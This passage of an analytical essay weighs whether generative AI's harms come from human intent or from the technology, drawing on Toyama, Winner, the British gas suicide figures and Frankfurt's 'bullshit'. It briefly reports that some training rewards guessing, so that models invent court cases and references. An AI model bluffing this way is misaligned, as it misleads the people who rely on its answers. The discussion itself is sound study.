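# Is generative AI's main harm a people problem or a technology problem?

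## What the dispute is about and how it could be settled

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The dispute centres on language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of writing and then produce new text one small piece at a time. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made one available to anyone with a web browser. People have since used generative AI to write scam emails and to fake nude photographs of classmates, and to write job applications, legal claims and letters to the council. Some of this does harm, and people disagree about where the harm comes from.

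An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or submitting forms, rather than only answering questions. Usage varies, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) also counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can search the web. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. Slop is AI-generated material that people produce in quantity with little effort or checking. A guardrail is an instruction, training method or filter meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around guardrails or switch to a tool that has none, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks.

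### The two theses

According to the amplification thesis, AI mainly enlarges what people already want and are able to do, for good or ill. A fraudster who writes ten scam emails a day by hand can send a hundred with a language model, but the motive and the lie are the same. In Arab News' *The real danger isn’t AI, it’s human stupidity*, Rafael Hernandez de Santiago calls most of the harm that people attribute to AI "a magnification of human flaws". The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *We shouldn’t blame AI for the stupid things that people do*, recalls news stories that blamed the classified-ads website Craigslist for robberies and murders because the criminals had found their victims there. A telephone or a newspaper advertisement would have served them as well. This comparison strengthens the thesis by adding the claim that, without the tool, the same person would do the same harm by other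 means. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama had already proposed a "law of amplification" for technology in general.

Someone with a genuine grievance against a bank can ask a chatbot to write the complaint and, five minutes later, have a twelve-page letter that cites regulations throughout and takes an office hours to check. Mark Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, describes such complaints in British financial services, where the concern is often legitimate but the letter can be far more complicated than the evidence behind it. These cases, in which nobody lies or means any harm, are the best evidence for the new-harm thesis, the claim that generative AI causes harms that existing human tendencies do not explain. As mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out, many public services kept demand down through friction,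 the time and skill that a request used to take. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, adds that the designers of legal and regulatory procedures assumed that few of the people entitled to use them ever would. When chatbots remove the effort of making a request, people acting in good faith can overwhelm an office.

Someone who favours the amplification thesis can fairly reply that the complainant already wanted to complain and that the chatbot only amplified the wish. But the wish was harmless, so the case does not fit Hernandez de Santiago's stronger claim that the harm is a magnified human *flaw*.

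### Cause, blame and remedy

Disputes over the two theses tend to treat three questions as one: what causes the harm, who is to blame for it, and which remedy works. The answers can differ, even within one writer's argument. Ingram blames the user, not the tool, and compares AI to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or kill someone. Yet Ingram also wants developers to train chatbots to recognise suicidal thinking and to stop inventing legal cases. The Arab News commentator calls the challenge moral, not technical, but also asks for regulation that rewards responsible companies. Neither writer is being inconsistent, because a user can be fully to blame for a harm that is best prevented by changing the tool.

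Fake intimate images show this most clearly. A person who makes a sexual picture of a classmate without consent deserves all the blame, but appeals to better character are unlikely to stop the next person. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought it was too late to recall general image models, which run on an ordinary laptop, but feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to making such images. The remedy they favoured restricts the supply of tools without shifting blame away from the people who use them.

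The long complaint letter reverses the pattern. The cause is clear, since text now takes little effort to produce, but hardly anyone is to blame. The quickest remedies burden innocent people. Schmitz and colleagues judge that fees and similar obstacles can stop most surges of requests, but often make access less fair for the people the service exists to help.

Knowing who is to blame is also a poor guide to protecting people who never used the tool. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system directly. Ingram's advice that users should check what a chatbot tells them may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't help people who are harmed by a chatbot they never used.

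### Marginal harm

Evidence can help most with the question of cause, but the question needs rewording first. When a person writes a scam email with a chatbot, the person and the chatbot are both among its causes, and arguing over which is the "real" one settles nothing. It is more useful to ask about marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If a burglar who found a house through Craigslist would otherwise have found one through the newspaper, Craigslist's marginal harm in that burglary is zero.

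Kapoor and colleagues developed a version of this idea for open models, which anyone can download and run. The analyst first names a specific threat, then establishes how much of it already existed and what defences society already had, and only then looks for evidence that the models add to it. The last steps are to assess how easily new defences could be built and to list the assumptions. For automated searching for software flaws, the added risk was low in early 2024, because attackers had had such tools for years and defenders could use them too. Models have improved enormously since, so that finding is out of date. For fake intimate images, the added risk was already considerable. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but image models let people with no editing skill make them.

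The answer depends on the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures how much more a determined user can do with AI than with public documents, search engines and ordinary software. A developer might prefer to compare a new model with last year's, but that creates what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem, in which every step looks small while the total keeps climbing. Because this dispute is about generative AI as a whole, the sensible baseline is a world without it.

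### A worked sum

Some home-made bookkeeping helps to show where the two theses part:

**harm = (willing people × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success) + burden on others from material meant harmlessly**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the same four multiplied terms to model nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI. The burden term has no standard form. The figures below are invented.

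| Situation | Willing people | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $500 | $50,000 |
| Ten times the attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | $500 | $500,000 |
| Ten times the people | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | $500 | $500,000 |
| Ten times the attempts, three times the people | 3,000 | 100 | 1% | $500 | $1,500,000 |

If the same thousand fraudsters each make ten times as many attempts, the marginal harm is $450,000, and all of it is amplification. If ten times as many people each make the original number of attempts, the loss is the same, but the tool has changed behaviour, because 9,000 people now commit fraud who did not before. An accurate total is therefore not enough to decide between the theses. The "volume uplift" that Murray and colleagues report has this limitation because it multiplies the number of people by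 the number of attempts per person, although they also estimate the two separately.

The calculation counts people as willing only if they would try to cheat when it took as much time, skill and money as it used to. If "willing" covered everyone who would cheat once it took none of these, no finding could count against the amplification thesis, because the 9,000 newcomers could be described as people who were always willing and lacked only the means. If ease triples the number of willing people, as in the last row of the table, the 2,000 newcomers account for $1,000,000 of the $1,500,000.

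That last figure assumes that newcomers are as good at fraud as experienced fraudsters, which is doubtful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models AI as drawing less skilled people towards the most difficult computer break-ins, where most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than the experts' did. In the same model, AI raises the success rate of easier attacks. If the 2,000 newcomers succeed only 0.2% of the time, they add $200,000 instead of $1,000,000. Estimating the damage therefore requires measuring how often new offenders succeed as well as counting them.

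Murray and colleagues found that the term AI changes most varied across their nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. This is a weak reason to doubt that "the same people, only more messages" describes all misuse. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

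The burden term can be large even without fraud. If 100,000 honest letters take 20 minutes each to read, reading them all takes 33,333 hours. Some of those hours would have been needed anyway. If 40,000 people would have written without AI, and their letters had taken ten minutes each to read, the total would have been 6,667 hours, so the marginal burden is 26,667 hours. In this example, both the number of letters and their length have grown. Schmitz and colleagues treat the two separately because a limit on the number of requests does little about long ones. The calculation also leaves out benefits, since some of the letters will win refunds for people who were owed the money and would never have managed the paperwork otherwise.

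### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are well suited to measuring how AI changes the chance of success, because a researcher can give one group the tool, withhold it from another and compare the results. They can also test whether people are more willing to cheat when cheating is easier, at least among volunteers playing for small stakes. They cannot measure how many fraudsters there are. Many experiments also fall short in practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes existing studies of harmful advantage, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control conditions, without which a study cannot show how much difference AI made.

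Market and institutional records are strongest on the burden term, since offices log what arrives and sometimes how long it takes to handle. They rarely show motive or establish that AI was the cause. Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge to AI. They state that their method permits no causal or quantitative claims. Only some of the twelve services whose volumes they plotted began to surge around the release of ChatGPT.

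Counts of deliberate misuse provide evidence about the number of successful attempts and the damage each one does. The number of people willing to try and the number of attempts they make are mostly unknown, because attackers do not publish their failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment also makes victims reluctant to report AI-enabled fraud, and that reported incidents are rising while systematic data on their frequency and severity remain scarce. A rising count could reflect more crime or more attention to it.

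Case reports can show how severe a harm was and how it came about step by step, but they can't show how often such harms occur. They are also the main source on harm to the user, which the sum has no term for. An example is a chatbot encouraging somebody's delusion.

Before-and-after comparisons come closest to answering the question of remedy. They can also isolate the effect of making requests easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2016 result, involving no language model, in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services. But other things change in the same months, and a new fee or policy may lower the number of requests by driving away the people with the best claims.

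### Which harm is the main one

Even complete figures would not settle which harm is the main one, because that depends on how the harms are compared. The fraud takes $500,000, and the honest letters take 33,333 hours to read. If an hour of staff time costs $15, the two are about equal in money. At $30, reading the letters costs about $1,000,000, twice as much as the fraud, which favors the new-harm thesis. If the measure is the number of people affected, the fraud has 1,000 victims (assuming nobody falls for it twice), while the letters may slightly delay a decision for everyone else in the queue.

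Severity supports the opposite conclusion. Losing $500 of rent money is worse than waiting another week for a reply, and a fake intimate image can be worse than either, even if the victim loses no money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated such images of them. A ranking by money or office hours would miss most of that harm.

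## The argument that technology amplifies what people already are

The best-known version of the amplification thesis comes from Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore and spent five years there trying to use computers to reduce poverty and improve schooling. He changed his mind because very few of the about 50 projects he ran or supervised worked well enough to expand, as he told Bergstein (2015) in *Putting Technology in Its Place*.

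### Toyama's law

Toyama's team worked in Indian government schools where pupils far outnumbered computers, so it wrote software that let several children share one machine, each with their own mouse and cursor. Five children at one computer could each learn as much as a child who had one alone, according to the University of Michigan's *How well does technology solve social problems?* (2015). When the researchers repeated the experiment in surrounding schools, it failed. The first school had a supportive principal and an interested teacher, and the others lacked that support.

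Cases like this led Toyama to what he calls the law of amplification. Newport's *Some Insights from a Geek's Heresy* quotes his definition from *Geek Heresy* (2015), that technology "amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions", like a lever. Capacity covers skill, education, contacts and organisation. Toyama credits much of the idea to Philip Agre, who argued that the internet changed nothing in politics by itself but could strengthen forces already at work.

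Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, treats technology as multiplying the good or harm people do, rather than adding a fixed amount. Suppose a tool triples whatever its user achieves (the numbers are invented). A strong teacher who did 10 units of good now does 30, and a weak one who did 1 now does 3, so the gap between them grows from 9 to 27. A corrupt official who did 10 units of harm now does 30, and someone who could do nothing before still does nothing.

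In Toyama's thought experiment, an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village each get the same computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity, and the academic raises far more. People's aims matter as well as their skills. Charities, companies and governments set up telecentres, a kind of internet café for poor villages, to bring lessons and medical advice, but the customers were often young men who came to play games and watch films.

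A tool that reaches people with different aims should therefore do good when some people use it and harm when others do, and the average may hide both effects. Toyama (2015) uses this reasoning in *Why Technology Alone Won't Fix Schools* to explain why mass purchases of school computers so rarely raise results. Some schools gain, weaker ones get distracted, and average results stay the same. He has since applied the law to generative AI in an essay for *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a collection by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues, where he observes that ChatGPT helps honest writers to brainstorm and bad students to cheat.

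The half of Toyama's law about capacity fits generative AI badly. He holds that technology cannot replace missing skill, but image models let people who cannot edit a photograph produce a convincing fake, and chatbots write regulatory complaints for people who have never read a regulation. In his own essay on AI, he expects companies to replace illustrators with image generators, which makes sense only if the software supplies a skill that the companies would otherwise have to hire. A defender of the law can reasonably answer that the software still does not supply the wish to make the picture, but then the law depends almost entirely on intent.

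### Tools without values

An older claim, that tools are value-neutral, lies behind Toyama's law. On this view, only what somebody does with a knife can be good or bad, not the knife itself. The claim's popular form is the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Philosophers seldom defend the claim outright. Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception, whose chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014) takes its title from the slogan.

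The claim that technology amplifies what people already are is easy to confuse with the claim that technology is neutral. Toyama himself, in *Can Technology End Poverty?* (2010), lists guns with computers and factories as powerful tools whose use depends on people. But neutrality is a claim about moral value and amplification is a claim about effects, so someone can believe that a gun has no moral qualities and also that more guns mean more deaths. John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, objects to neutrality on the grounds that guns make a particular kind of killing much more likely and that neutrality seems to absolve the people who design them. The first objection is about cause and the second is about blame, so a neutralist can accept the first and still hold that technology is neutral.

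Writers who apply the idea to AI are mostly concerned with who is to blame. Mathew Ingram asks whether a manufacturer is at fault if someone uses a child's inflatable bath toy as a life preserver and drowns. The May 2026 column in Arab News grants that dangerous tools can fall into the wrong hands, but it holds users, executives and policymakers responsible. It argues that if automation puts employees out of work, that is because executives chose efficiency over retraining.

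*别把所有锅都甩给AI* ("Don't dump all the blame on AI"), an August 2026 editorial from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, is about carelessness more than malice (Qin, 2026). In the city of Linfen, an AI-generated public-service poster showed pedestrians whose heads and feet pointed in different directions, and a broom poking through a street cleaner's rubbish bag. Nobody had caught the errors. Qin also describes people who ate wild mushrooms after asking AI to identify them and lawyers who cited invented cases. Most of them blamed the AI, which Qin compares to walking with your eyes shut and blaming the road when you fall. AI cannot bear legal responsibility under current law, so it falls on the user or the provider. Qin adds that providers should improve their products and tell users what they need to know.

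### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers' case runs roughly as follows:

1. People deceived, cheated and cut corners before generative AI existed.
2. The tool has no aims of its own.
3. Therefore people's aims explain the harm.

The first step of the argument is Rowe's claim, in *Technology amplifies what you choose to point it at*, that AI "doesn't create new categories of harm or benefit". This is true, but it supports less than it appears to, because whether a category is new depends on how finely one draws it. Deception is as old as speech, but until recently a boy who can't draw couldn't take a classmate's holiday photograph and make a realistic nude picture of her in a minute. The amount of harm can also differ greatly within the same category, as it does between a town with ten burglaries a year and a town with a thousand.

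The argument's second step, that the technology has no aims of its own, is harder to defend for agents that take steps nobody requested, but it can be accepted in the ordinary case of a user who asks a chatbot for a scam email. A chatbot without aims isn't to blame for the scam, but it may still have contributed to the harm. Qin is right that someone who walks with closed eyes should not blame the road, but if two hundred people fall on the same stretch in a month, the council should check the paving.

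Toyama's own multiplication shows why the conclusion does not follow. He compared different schools that had the same software, so the people explained the difference. The dispute about generative AI mostly compares the same society before and after 2022, a period in which the software has changed enormously and human character has changed little. If the corrupt official does 30 units of harm where he used to do 10, all 30 depend on his dishonesty, but the extra 20 would not exist without the tool. Toyama's fieldwork is good evidence that people determine whether a technology's effects are good or bad, but it is not evidence that the effects are small, and he never claimed it was.

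The argument concludes that the tool hardly matters because the aims are human. This follows only if people would have done the same harm anyway, which is the claim behind Ingram's Craigslist comparison. Ingram writes that a user who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character could just as easily have talked to an ex-girlfriend and made the same decision. That may be true, but the argument requires the much stronger claim that the user would have made the same decision without the chatbot.

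### Designs that favour some uses

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) made a different argument against the neutrality of technology, that machines and structures can embody "specific forms of power and authority". His famous example is a group of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the parks. The road would favour people who owned cars, whatever purpose a driver used it for.

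The story about Moses's bridges may not be true. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, in a 1999 article that Pitt cites, put it among the "urban legends" of technology studies. Winner's argument doesn't depend on it, because his essay also discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s to replace picking by hand. The machine was expensive and paid off on large farms, and small growers and farm workers lost out even though nobody had planned it.

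Defenders of amplification have a good reply to the example of the overpasses. If the story is true, Moses wanted to exclude people and used the overpasses to do it, so the technology amplified its designer's intent. They can say something similar about the harvester, since large growers wanted cheaper tomatoes. Toyama's essay on AI makes this argument about jobs. Owners have always replaced workers with machines when it was profitable, so he expects them to do it again. He looks to law, contracts or even outright bans on a technology to stop them, and it is a misreading to quote him against regulation.

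If "people" includes designers, owners and investors, as this reply holds, however, the thesis no longer supports the advice to blame the user and leave the tool alone. Roberts (2016), in a review of *Geek Heresy*, thinks that Toyama pays too little attention to inequalities of power, and the harvester shows why this matters. The growers intended to save money. Saying that their intent explains the ruin of their smaller neighbours stretches "intent" to cover anything that follows from what somebody wanted.

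Some of Toyama's evidence also suggests that design matters. In *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, he cites randomised trials in Indian and Colombian schools by the economist Leigh Linden, which found that computers helped pupils when they supplemented a teacher's lessons and did harm when they replaced the teacher. Toyama rightly takes this as proof that the teacher matters. But the way the technology was set up also decided whether it did good or harm, with no change in what anybody wanted.

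Developers have designed some image models specifically to make sexual pictures, and such models are not neutral tools. Design can also discourage a use, as guardrails do. Ingram wants chatbots trained to recognise suicidal thinking, and so must believe that design affects what happens to users. The remaining disagreement is about how large that effect is.

### When ease produces the act

Criminologists have spent decades studying the claim that people would have done it anyway. Opportunity theory, whose best-known proponents include Marcus Felson and Ronald Clarke, holds that the ease of committing a crime helps determine whether it happens at all, as well as where and how. The obvious objection is displacement, meaning that a thief thwarted by car alarms will rob someone in the street instead. Clarke chose suicide as a hard case because its motives are so deep that people would be expected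 to find another way.

British homes once burned gas that contained carbon monoxide, and many people used it to end their lives. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide for reasons unrelated to suicide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

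Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives figures from the same research for 1958 and 1977, and the pattern looks less clear over that longer period. The rounded numbers in the table follow from the 40% share.

| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | almost none | about 3,690 |
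| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by about 2,290 and other suicides rose by about 260. If other suicides would otherwise have held steady, at most one person in nine switched method. Between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and other suicides rose by 1,275, so on the same assumption nearly half might have switched. But other suicides had already risen by about 770 by 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only about 350, so switching cannot explain most of that early rise.

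Something else was pushing suicide up, possibly unemployment. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by means other than gas rose and fell with unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Any two series that both climb for years will correlate, so this is not strong evidence that unemployment caused the rise. It does fit the timing in Kreitman's earlier study, *The coal gas story* (1976), in which gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as carbon monoxide disappeared from the gas supply. If other suicides would have risen anyway, the change of gas saved more lives than the fall in the total suggests.

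Scotland and the Netherlands also changed their gas but saw smaller effects. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued that a general rise in suicide had masked the benefit there, but conceded that their evidence did not rule out switching to other methods. Lester's later analyses found signs of switching in the Netherlands and none in Scotland. In Lester's review of his and his colleagues' studies of medicines and gases, all 12 found fewer suicides by the restricted method, and two found clear switching. For firearms, all 19 analyses found fewer firearm suicides, but 12 also found switching. So people do switch, sometimes in large numbers, but the British figures make it very hard to believe that nearly everyone did.

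Clarke and Mayhew concluded that if opportunity affects whether people carry out even an act with such strong motives, it should affect ordinary offences more. This is plausible for a student who cheats on an essay at midnight, but doubtful for someone who lives off fraud and will look for another method when one stops working. Lester's results for homicide also count against applying the gas finding directly to crime, since only 9 of 17 analyses clearly found that fewer guns went with fewer gun killings. And the gas study concerns the removal of an easy means, whereas generative AI adds one. The study does not prove that adding an easy means has the opposite effect, though it would be odd if it had none.

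### The trouble with latent tendencies

A defender of amplification can explain all of this by saying that the people saved by the change of gas were already in despair, so the gas had only amplified an existing tendency. Toyama argues the same way about the gun slogan. In his 2011 paper, he agrees with the gun lobby that violence needs human intent and with its opponents that guns "magnify latent hurtful intent", and concludes that amplification reconciles the two views. It does, but the thesis again becomes impossible to refute if the offence is the only sign of the tendency.

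The economists Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson gave laptops to a randomly chosen group of Californian students. The students used the laptops for social media and games, and their grades, test scores and attendance did not improve. Toyama argues that children want both to learn and to play, and that the laptops amplified both wishes, but the wish to play was stronger. If grades had gone up, his law that technology amplifies what people already are could have explained that too, on the grounds that the wish to learn was stronger. Because the law fits either result, the trial doesn't test it, although the trial is good evidence against handing out laptops.

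Archon Fung raised a related difficulty in Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*. Fung argued that people often find out what they want from a technology only after they have it, so motives cannot be understood apart from particular tools. The people who brought mobile phones to Nigeria probably did not guess that traders would use them to pass on market prices. Pedro Ferreira, a reader of the blog Toyama wrote as the Jester (2010), added that any community contains conflicting aims, so a tool that strengthens one faction can change what the community as a whole wants.

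Toyama answered critics of this kind that new behaviour usually has an old root. The mobile-money service M-PESA, for instance, built on an existing custom of sending money home to the countryside. A tendency that researchers can detect beforehand is a real explanation, and anyone could have observed this custom before M-PESA existed. *Geek Heresy* sets this standard when it says that what people get out of technology depends on what they can and want to do "even without technology", a passage quoted in the AAUP's *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*.

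Read literally, the claim that technology amplifies what people already are is one that evidence could refute. It implies that AI changes how much harm people do if they were already willing to do it, but not how many people are willing, or what happens to others when nobody means harm. "Willing" here means willing even when causing harm took as much time, skill and money as it did before AI. This version is stricter than Toyama's law, which concerns technology's "primary effect" and so allows exceptions, but anyone who says the problem is people has to defend it.

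Each part of the argument needs different evidence. Experiments in which people can hand a task to a machine test whether those who would have stayed honest begin to cheat. A count of election deepfakes is a weaker test. A low count suggests that cheap tools led few new people to deceive, but a high count would not show how many people made the fakes.

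## The argument that cheap text without an author's intent is a new kind of harm

On a strict reading of the amplification thesis, AI only amplifies harm that people were already inclined to cause. Defenders of the new-harm thesis think AI also causes harm that nobody was inclined to cause, and some of them blame its design. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the argument of two law professors, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, that AI systems are incompatible with the rule of law, universities and a free press, for reasons that don't necessarily involve misuse.

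Two arguments can support this claim. The first is that a language model's text has no author who means it. The second is that the text takes so little effort to produce that readers can no longer learn anything about the sender from it. Either can be true without the other. A job applicant may read an AI-written letter carefully and stand behind every word, but the letter will still be no evidence of effort. A manager may send out one report a year that no human has read. Colleagues would then rely on claims that nobody made, even though the number of reports had not grown.

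### Speech without regard for truth

The vocabulary for the argument about intent comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His essay "On Bullshit" (1986) distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his words are true and hides that he doesn't care. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people are what make it wonderful. The politician has no idea whether this is true and doesn't mind whether anyone believes it, as long as he seems sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because the liar at least pays attention to the truth.

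Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a different claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), that language models produce text with no communicative intent behind it. Communicative intent is a speaker's aim of getting a hearer to believe or do something through words. Someone who tells a driver that the bridge is out wants the driver to stop. A model that produces the same sentence, on their account, has strung together words that resemble its training text, without any understanding of the bridge or the driver. Readers supply the meaning because they have a lifelong habit of assuming that fluent language comes from someone with something to say.

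In their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. ChatGPT produces a likely continuation of the text so far, whether the court case it names is real or invented. They argue that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design directs them towards sounding convincing. They call this indifference "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, and they are less sure that ChatGPT is capable of that.

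This argument is hard to reconcile with Bender's. As Fisher points out, wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh", and pebbles on a beach may spell "hi", but neither the wind nor the beach has said anything. If a model has no communicative intent, it may not be saying anything either, and then it can't be careless about the truth of what it says. Fisher avoids this problem by looking at the model's process instead of its attitudes. A model bullshits, in Fisher's sense, if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

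On this definition, a model can stop being indifferent to truth. In October 2023, Fisher prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and got a cheerful account of the splash, the photographers and Major's good-natured smile. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two replies can't establish that, but they suggest that indifference to truth is a feature of particular versions of a product, not of language models in general.

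### Who supplies the intent

Defenders of the amplification thesis can reply that the model's lack of intent doesn't matter, because people supply it. The linguist Mark Liberman, in a Language Log post named after Hicks et al.'s paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, describes chatbots as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". The paper partly agrees, since it regards a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as a bullshitter. One of Liberman's readers thought the real issue was a "huge latent demand for bullshit answers".

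The reply is right when a user decides what the text should claim. A fraudster who asks for a message from a fake bank intends the lies in it. People can also adopt a text after the fact. In *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, Earp (2026) published an essay that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced with minimal prompting and editing. Earp told readers to take the name in the byline as something like editorship, or "schmauthorship". Earp contributed little to the wording but chose to publish the essay and explained where it came from, so readers who disagree can still take their objections to Earp.

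Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for "a report on spring sales" and forwards the file to the finance director without opening it. On page six, the report attributes a rise in returns to faulty packaging, and the director cancels the packaging contract. The manager didn't mean her to believe that the packaging was faulty, because he doesn't know the sentence is there. The chatbot's developer intended it to be useful and to sound natural, but has never heard of the company. The manager did intend to look as if he had done the work, so Frankfurt's account fits him well, but he would have had the same intention if the report had given a different cause for the returns.

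Executives signed letters they hadn't read long before 2022, but an assistant had written those letters and meant them, and the recipient could call and ask what a sentence was based on. If a manager sends the finance director a generated report he hasn't read and she asks about page six, he will have to read it for the first time. She may also draw conclusions from what the report leaves out. If it doesn't mention the Leeds shop, she will assume that Leeds is fine, because someone who knew of trouble there would have mentioned it. But nobody chose to leave Leeds out, so the omission isn't evidence that the shop is fine.

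Promotional email can also lack an author's intent. In *AI Slop and Human Play*, the writer Postrel describes offers to publicise her book *The Fabric of Civilization*, some unsigned and apparently sent with no human involved. Someone presumably set up each campaign to get customers, but possibly no one wanted to tell Postrel anything in particular. She also has trouble telling machine-written press releases from bad human ones, so readers often can't know whether anyone meant what they are reading.

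The manager's laziness isn't new, and he deserves the blame for the cancelled contract. Responsibility doesn't always require intent, because a company can discipline him for recklessness without proving that he meant to mislead anyone. Discipline is harder when nobody can find the sender. Physics World's *In the age of AI we must double down on the skills* contrasts papers by human authors, who faced consequences for fraud, with a future in which readers have to ask whether an article's authors ever existed.

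Harm without intent is not new, since careless drivers also cause it. But a manager who skipped the work used to have no report to send, or one so thin that readers could tell, and he can now send forty fluent pages. The argument about intent is therefore strongest when text also takes little effort to produce, although the two claims are logically independent. The harm depends on the setting too, since a report that is filed unread hurts nobody. So and Long (2026) argue in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* that setting matters for AI content generally.

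### Whether models have something like aims

The packaging example assumes that the model means nothing by its words. Philosophers have recently disputed how far that is true. Wyatt, in *Output first*, describes Gunkel and Coghlan's 2025 objection that developers train some models specifically to give correct answers, and that those models appear to track the truth. If so, calling them wholly indifferent to the truth is misleading.

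Training can also push the other way. OpenAI researchers, whom Wyatt quotes, argued in 2025 that models invent things because standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, so leaving a blank is better. A system trained under the first rule will tend to bluff, and one trained under the second will tend to admit ignorance. Both tendencies resemble aims, whether or not the system wants anything.

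Wyatt prefers to judge the text rather than the system, and proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. If ChatGPT were asked for five recent articles and listed five that don't exist, as Wyatt imagines, its answer would be bullshit, but a report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper would not be. Hicks et al. would have to call both bullshit, which is hard to accept. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also finds that their argument has implausible implications, and turns to philosophical theories of what artefacts are for, since a corkscrew has the purpose of pulling corks without any desire to pull them.

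None of this shows that models have intentions as people do. But evidence that they did would not help the amplification thesis. The intention behind the claim about the packaging would then be the model's, not the manager's or the developer's, and the premise that the tool has no aims of its own would be false. The supplied-intent reply works best when a person has read the text and decided to stand by it.

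### How a letter carried information

The argument about cost doesn't depend on what models intend. It comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how employers can pick good workers when they can't observe ability before hiring. He answered that they can look for a costly signal, which tells others about its sender because it is harder for some senders to produce than for others. His main example was education. In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford borrows a similar condition from evolutionary biology, that a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs honest senders.

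Suppose a tailored cover letter takes an able applicant one hour to write and a weaker applicant four, and either would spend up to three hours on one to improve their chance of a job. AI then cuts the writing time to six minutes for both.

| | Able applicant | Weaker applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending a letter | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to write it without AI | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Gain or loss without AI | gains 2 hours | loses 1 hour |
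| Time to write it with AI | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Gain with AI | 2 hours 54 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |

Without AI, only the able applicants write. If 20 of 100 applicants are able, the employer receives 20 letters, all from able people. With AI, all 100 applicants write, and 20 of the letters come from able people. That is the same proportion as among all applicants, so the employer learns nothing about an applicant's ability from the letter.

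The letters chatbots write may all be excellent. Solove (2026), in *What's AI Slop?*, quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of slop as "digital content of low quality", but low quality isn't the problem with these letters, because a good letter would still stand out if chatbots wrote bad ones.

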